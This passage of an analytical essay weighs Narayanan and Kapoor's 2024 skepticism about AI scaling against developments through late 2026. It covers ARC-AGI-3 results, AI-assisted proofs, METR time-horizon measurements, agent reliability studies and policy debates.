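| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The first row comes from Chollet and colleagues and the second from ARC Prize (2025), the foundation's report on that year's competition. Most of the later figures are in ARC Prize's running table of results. The 70.3% comes from Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), which quotes the foundation.

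In the standard setup described in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, every company's model works through the same plain interface and carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* objects that commercial developers tune such software to each model. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one is closer to how customers use them. ARC Prize began reporting adapted results with GPT-6, so the fair comparison with July's 7.8% is 62.7%, which is still a rise of about 55 points in two months.

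High scores on ARC-AGI-2 are weaker evidence of learning than they appear to be. The foundation suspects that developers, on purpose or not, trained models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours in its reasoning, although its prompt had mentioned neither the numbering nor the test. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its scored games are private and its designers required each game to differ from the others. In the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of levels. Developers may have trained models on invented games too, but a model that works out a new game in fewer moves than most people is learning at least something as it plays.

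ARC Prize doesn't regard the result as proof of AGI, since the games have fixed rules and definite goals. Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called it impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but expected plenty of trouble with open-ended work.

### Mathematical proofs

Mathematics offers a cleaner test because nobody can have trained a model on a proof that didn't exist. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof had 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

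Earlier in the year, another AI model had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample was very quick to verify and highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

If a "task" means a particular problem, these results refute the view that models learn only tasks in their training data. The view is easier to defend if a task means a kind of work, such as proving theorems, since training data contains many proofs and developers can produce more. *ARC-AGI-3* takes roughly this position. It holds that reasoning models can automate a field when they already know enough about it and can get exact feedback on their answers. But if all theorem proving counts as one familiar task, the view rules out much less than Narayanan and Kapoor's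 wording suggested.

The Riemann proof also settles the essay's question about very long outputs. Its 17 million lines took millions of tokens to write, and those tokens clearly helped. Stroebl and colleagues' analysis would predict the fewest obstacles in this case, because Lean rejects every invalid proof. But Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end.

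### Ord's case that reinforcement learning scales poorly

In October 2025, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning would soon become too expensive to keep driving progress. Ord measured the slopes of OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3. Giving a model 100 times as much computation per answer typically raised its score on a test like AIME from about 20% to 80%, but the same rise took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. Ord attributed this to feedback, which pretraining gives on every token, whereas reinforcement learning may give it only on whether the final answer was right, after a reasoning model has written thousands of tokens.

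The early gains still took little extra compute because companies had been using almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought xAI had reached that point with Grok 4 and that the other leading companies were close. They would then have to depend on longer reasoning, which adds to the cost of every answer.

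One reply was that someone could have made the same argument in 2023, when pretraining was slowing and reasoning models had yet to appear. Another was that better algorithms and chips were together equivalent to a roughly tenfold increase in compute every 1.6 years. Ord largely accepted both points and maintained only that, without a new approach, extra compute would soon help much less.

The rapid gains of 2026 don't show that Ord misread the charts. Kaplan's disclosure that better methods drove most of Anthropic's progress is compatible with poor returns from compute and with the replies. But Ord's slopes came from the models of 2024 and 2025, and longer reasoning doesn't always cost more. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, raising GPT-6 Astra's reasoning effort from none to the maximum lifted its score from 35.2% to 62.7% and cut the cost from about $50,000 to $26,000, presumably because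 it wasted fewer moves. Low effort, however, did worse than none.

### Research without a reliable checker

The best evidence that progress has remained uneven comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026), which Narayanan co-authored. The researchers gave AI agents the main questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents couldn't look up the answers because the papers were unpublished. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was about detecting when the input to a model for tabular data no longer resembles the data it was built for.

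Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips for experiments. It had to produce a paper good enough for the conference. The original authors graded the results from 1 to 6 and gave the persona paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. A similar agent had previously built and released an iPhone app by itself, and the December 2024 essay had suggested that better agents might produce working apps. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the researchers' own initial hypotheses.

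When those hypotheses got bad results in small tests on invented or hand-picked data, the agents discarded them and settled for narrower, duller claims. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Neither agent started over, although both finished with more than half their model budget unspent. They also lost track of instructions, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

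Kirgis and colleagues grouped these problems into five failures: poor judgment about what counts as good research, uncreative responses to setbacks, failure to abandon dead ends, poor awareness of time and money, and drift from instructions. They repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's scaffold and saw much the same failures, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days.

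Two papers are too few to show how often agents fail at research, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. Several of the study's authors were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they disclose this as a possible bias. The human researchers had spent months on their papers and used far more computing time. The study also predates GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so it provides little evidence about the strongest models of December 2026.

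The agents' own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance. They found many of the faults the human experts later raised, but listed them among minor complaints, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats. If such reviews can reliably tell good research from bad, companies could use them to train models, much as DeepSeek used known answers. This study can't show whether the reviews are that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

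## Predicting abilities from trends, and the authors' later view

Under the heading "Trend extrapolation is baseless speculation", "AI Scaling Myths" describes two older technologies whose speeds stopped rising, although anyone who had only the graphs would have predicted further increases. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s. By then the processor was no longer the main limit on a computer's performance, so manufacturers decided that faster clocks were too costly and mostly pointless. Aircraft speeds stopped rising in the 1970s, mainly because the market came to value fuel efficiency more.

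But people in those industries had more than the graphs to go on, because they knew what fuel cost and what was slowing computers down. The two examples are a good argument against extending a trend without asking what drives it, but a weaker one against forecasts that model the causes, such as how many chips companies can buy.

### Are new abilities really sudden?

Even a dependable trend helps only if it measures something people care about. Next-token error falls smoothly as models grow, but some abilities seem to appear all at once. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google drew attention to this by listing tasks on which models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size. In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

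Suppose the answer to a sum is ten tokens long, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it passes with probability p^10. It passes about once in 1,000 attempts when p is 0.5, 11% of the time when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9, and 90% when p is 0.99. As the accuracy per token rises steadily, the test score stays near zero and then shoots up.

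The jump is real for someone who needs the sum, because an answer with nine of its ten tokens correct is useless. But a researcher tracking p could have predicted the jump. Narayanan and Kapoor conceded this in their footnote, though they doubted that anyone could easily find such a measure for tasks that combine several skills. Fixing a bug in a large program, for example, involves reading, planning and testing, and has no obvious equivalent of p.

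### METR's time horizon

METR's best-known attempt at a smooth measure is the 50% time horizon, which it introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes humans, that a model completes 50% of the time.

METR's method has three steps, which it describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then has an AI agent attempt each task six times. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The curve can be written as

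P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If k were 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks.

METR's 2025 paper found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. These are some of the measurements since then:

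| Model | METR added it | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | about 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |

The figure for o3 is from the paper's later version, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, and the last two are from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. At one doubling every seven months, 50 minutes in April 2025 would have become about 2 hours 20 minutes by February 2026. The measured figure for Opus 4.6 was five times that. METR enlarged its set of tasks between the two measurements, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, but even the lower bound is more than double the extrapolation.

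In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast that the best horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year. By March, the horizon was growing as predicted, but so quickly that the forecast looked much too low. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once, and Cotra now guessed that the year-end figure would pass 100 hours if anyone could still measure it.

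METR's tasks are running out, however. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. There are other problems with reading the chart literally:

- Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.
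- ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, varied how the analysis treats uncertain human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way.
- The human times are for people new to the project. Someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

The time horizon only partly addresses the point in Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote. It rises fairly smoothly and covers tasks that combine skills, but it doesn't predict which tasks a model will complete. Of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

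METR in effect also agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about plateaus. It doesn't fit an S-shaped curve because it has seen no slowdown, and because small differences in the early part of such a curve can produce very different ceilings. The data can support a forecast for the next year or so, but not an estimate of where growth will stop.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR scores its original tasks automatically. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. Most jobs are more like the messier tasks.

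In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives a doubling time of four months for the original chart, close to the faster recent pace. Models did less well on tasks that required judgment. METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed were useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. But models are improving at these tasks too. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

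In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared time horizons estimated from benchmark scores with figures OpenAI and Google released on real work inside the companies. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times Google's. Naam's numbers imply an internal horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Naam discusses the objection that some of the gap may come from tasks nobody could have completed. Anthropic has released no comparable data. Still, such a large gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that Aschenbrenner treated benchmark scores as real-world usefulness.

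### Scott Alexander's two replies

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander answers a common argument for expecting AI progress to stall, that all exponentials eventually become sigmoids, or S-shaped curves. Alexander accepts that growth must flatten but argues that this doesn't help predict when. Forecasters have repeatedly predicted that the growth of solar power was about to level off, but it kept growing. Early in 2026 a team from Wharton fitted flattening curves to METR's data, and the next model did better than they had forecast.

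Alexander would prefer a forecast based on the causes of growth. For someone who claims not to understand the causes, Alexander recommends Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If it has lasted T years, the chance that it lasts at least t more is

T / (T + t)

AI scaling had lasted seven years, counting from 2019, so the chance that it would end within another two was 1 − 7/9, or 22%. In June 2024, when the trend was about five years old, the same rule would have given it a two-in-three chance of lasting until the end of 2026.

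This corrects the post's heading more than its argument. Narayanan and Kapoor didn't predict an early plateau, so the absence of one doesn't refute them. Alexander usefully adds that even when the date is unknown, some dates are more likely than others. The word "baseless" wrongly suggests that all guesses are equally bad.

*New Paradigms Won't Save You* addresses people who think AGI must be far away because it needs a fundamentally new method. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was nine years old, so Lindy's Law gives a 25% chance of an equally important advance within three years. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it gives the same chance within about five years. Companies already have the chips to scale up a new method quickly.

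The answer depends heavily on what counts as a new method. Alexander's list of landmarks includes chatbots in 2022 and reasoning in 2024. If AGI needs only one more advance of that size, the rule gives a 25% chance of getting it within about eight months, but the wait could be much longer if AGI needs several advances as big as the transformer.

Alexander's second essay doesn't contradict Narayanan and Kapoor either, because they said that an unknown number of steps remained and gave no dates for them. But it does show that people should take little comfort from their claim that there is "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI", since AGI could still arrive within a few years even if the claim is true.

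### AI as normal technology

From 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote less about how far models would improve and more about what would happen if they did. They set out their view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" to class it with electricity and the internet, which transformed society through people and institutions, rather than with a superintelligence that acts on its own.

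Narayanan summarised the theory in a keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2026, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). A technology affects the economy in four stages, which he illustrated with software:

1. Capabilities: models get better at writing code.
2. Products: companies build coding agents, which make those capabilities usable.
3. Early adoption: programmers learn by trial and error how to work with the agents.
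4. Adaptation: organisations, jobs and laws change to take advantage of them.

Narayanan expects the last stage to take decades and thinks it has barely begun. He compares it to the electrification of factories. Owners first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept everything else the same, which gained them little. The large gains came after about 40 years, when they had rearranged factories around the assembly line and changed how they hired and trained workers.

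The theory develops a remark in the 2024 post that capability was no longer the barrier to adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor first used it as a reason for companies not to build bigger models, and later as a reason to expect slow economic change however good the models get. The theory therefore doesn't depend on scaling failing, or on any of the post's claims about data and model size.

Software engineering is another example of the bottleneck. Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of an engineer's work. The rest is deciding what to build and taking responsibility for the result. If agents cut coding time to zero and changed nothing else, a project would still take two thirds as long, so engineers would be 1.5 times as productive rather than ten times. The estimate is rough, and the conclusion holds only while agents can't do much of the other two thirds.

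### Reliability

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspected that businesses were slow to adopt agents because the agents were unreliable. In February 2026 they and Stephan Rabanser published a study, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, which proposed that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, as Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2026) noted. According to Narayanan's keynote, it grouped ten to twelve measures under four headings:

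- Consistency: does the agent get the same result each time?
- Robustness: does it still work after a small change in its environment?
- Calibration: can it tell whether it has succeeded?
- Operational safety: when it fails, can people recover from the failure?

Two agents with 70% accuracy can differ greatly in consistency. One might always succeed on the same seven tasks out of ten, and a business could safely give it those seven. The other might have a 70% chance of success on every task, so it would complete the same task correctly five times in a row only 17% of the time.

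The team used two benchmarks to test models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. Narayanan concluded that an agent can't yet be general-purpose, fully automated and trusted with high-stakes work at the same time.

METR's 2025 paper, by contrast, attributed longer time horizons mainly to "greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes". Both findings can be true, because an agent that recovers from more of its errors will finish more long tasks, which raises its accuracy, but may still fail unpredictably on the others. The study also predates GPT-6 and Fable 5.2, so reliability may have improved since.

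### Recursive self-improvement and "AGI is already here"

Narayanan said in the keynote that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike its past ones. The main candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems builds a better one.

Narayanan takes this possibility seriously but thinks the term covers very different things. At one extreme, a model proposes thousands of small changes to its own design and a program keeps those that work, which he calls glorified hyperparameter search. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of the hundreds of thousands of people who do AI research worldwide. He expects the near-term version to improve things that are easy to check, such as speed and efficiency, but not to automatically produce humanlike AI, economic transformation or superintelligence, which he treats as separate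 developments. Drugs designed by a superintelligent AI, for instance, would still have to go through clinical trials.

The argument from creativity has become outdated fastest. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from a few possible counterexamples in narrow fields. Four months later, Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. The result fits Narayanan's distinction between verifiable and other tasks, because a computer can check such a proof. But finding a proof is different from checking one, and "nowhere close" is now hard to defend for mathematics.

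Some evidence suggests that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal information and, according to Newsroom America, found a possible doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can't tell from this whether the discontinuity Narayanan allowed for has begun.

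In the keynote, Narayanan also agreed that AGI is already here in one sense, which looks like a reversal. He meant that today's models could transform the economy over the next couple of decades even if they never improved, as people gradually removed the obstacles to using them. He did not claim that current models met the 2024 post's stricter definition of AGI.

He said that AI companies would not overcome the obstacles he listed in the lab, but one of them, reliability, is partly a property of the model. If unreliable agents are holding businesses back, a better model could reduce the delay.

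### Derek Thompson's objection

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), the journalist Derek Thompson accepted much of the economic argument. More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, growth was average, American unemployment was below 5%, and radiologists' jobs and wages were still rising. These figures fit slow diffusion, but they would look much the same just before a sudden change.

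Thompson's disagreement was about danger. He argued that new AI abilities can surprise even the developers, so governments may need extraordinary powers to stop companies from releasing dangerous models. Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), conceding that their economic argument doesn't cover misuse, because an attacker doesn't need to wait for organisations to adapt. But they thought restricting releases would burden innocent companies and users, and would not work for long. Nuclear controls rely on enriched uranium being hard to get, whereas the methods for building AI are widely known and rival states can catch up within months. They preferred resilience, which means strengthening society's defences so that an attack does less damage.

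Narayanan and Kapoor's own 2024 post gives Thompson some support. If it is "anyone's guess" which abilities the next model will bring, the same is true of its dangerous abilities, and a government can't easily build defences against a threat it hasn't thought of. Resilience therefore has to work against surprises as well as known threats, though this doesn't make restrictions effective.

### The missing quadrant

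By late 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor were treating further rapid progress as likely. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a non-profit research organisation called STABL and set out its view on a chart whose two axes are how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles to that transformation. They criticise people who expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. They take both the power and the obstacles seriously. For example, if clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, they want to ask how to make trials faster.

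They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Their evidence includes the rejected research papers. Naam's comparison also supports this view, since OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. METR's ratings of evaluation designs show improvement on open-ended work too, so a growing gap would mean that progress there is slower than on verifiable tasks.

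In the March essay, Cotra suggests how agents might get around part of the gap. Very long projects usually break down into shorter ones, so agents that can reliably do two weeks of work might manage a project of any length, with some supervising and others doing the pieces. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because people on a project rely on a shared understanding that written records don't capture. Dividing up the work would make long projects easier, but someone would still have to judge which ideas were worth pursuing.

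Neither Narayanan nor Kapoor appears to have published an assessment of how the 2024 post held up. As of September 2026, they still included it in their list of their most important essays, with its original subtitle, "Scaling will run out. The question is when."
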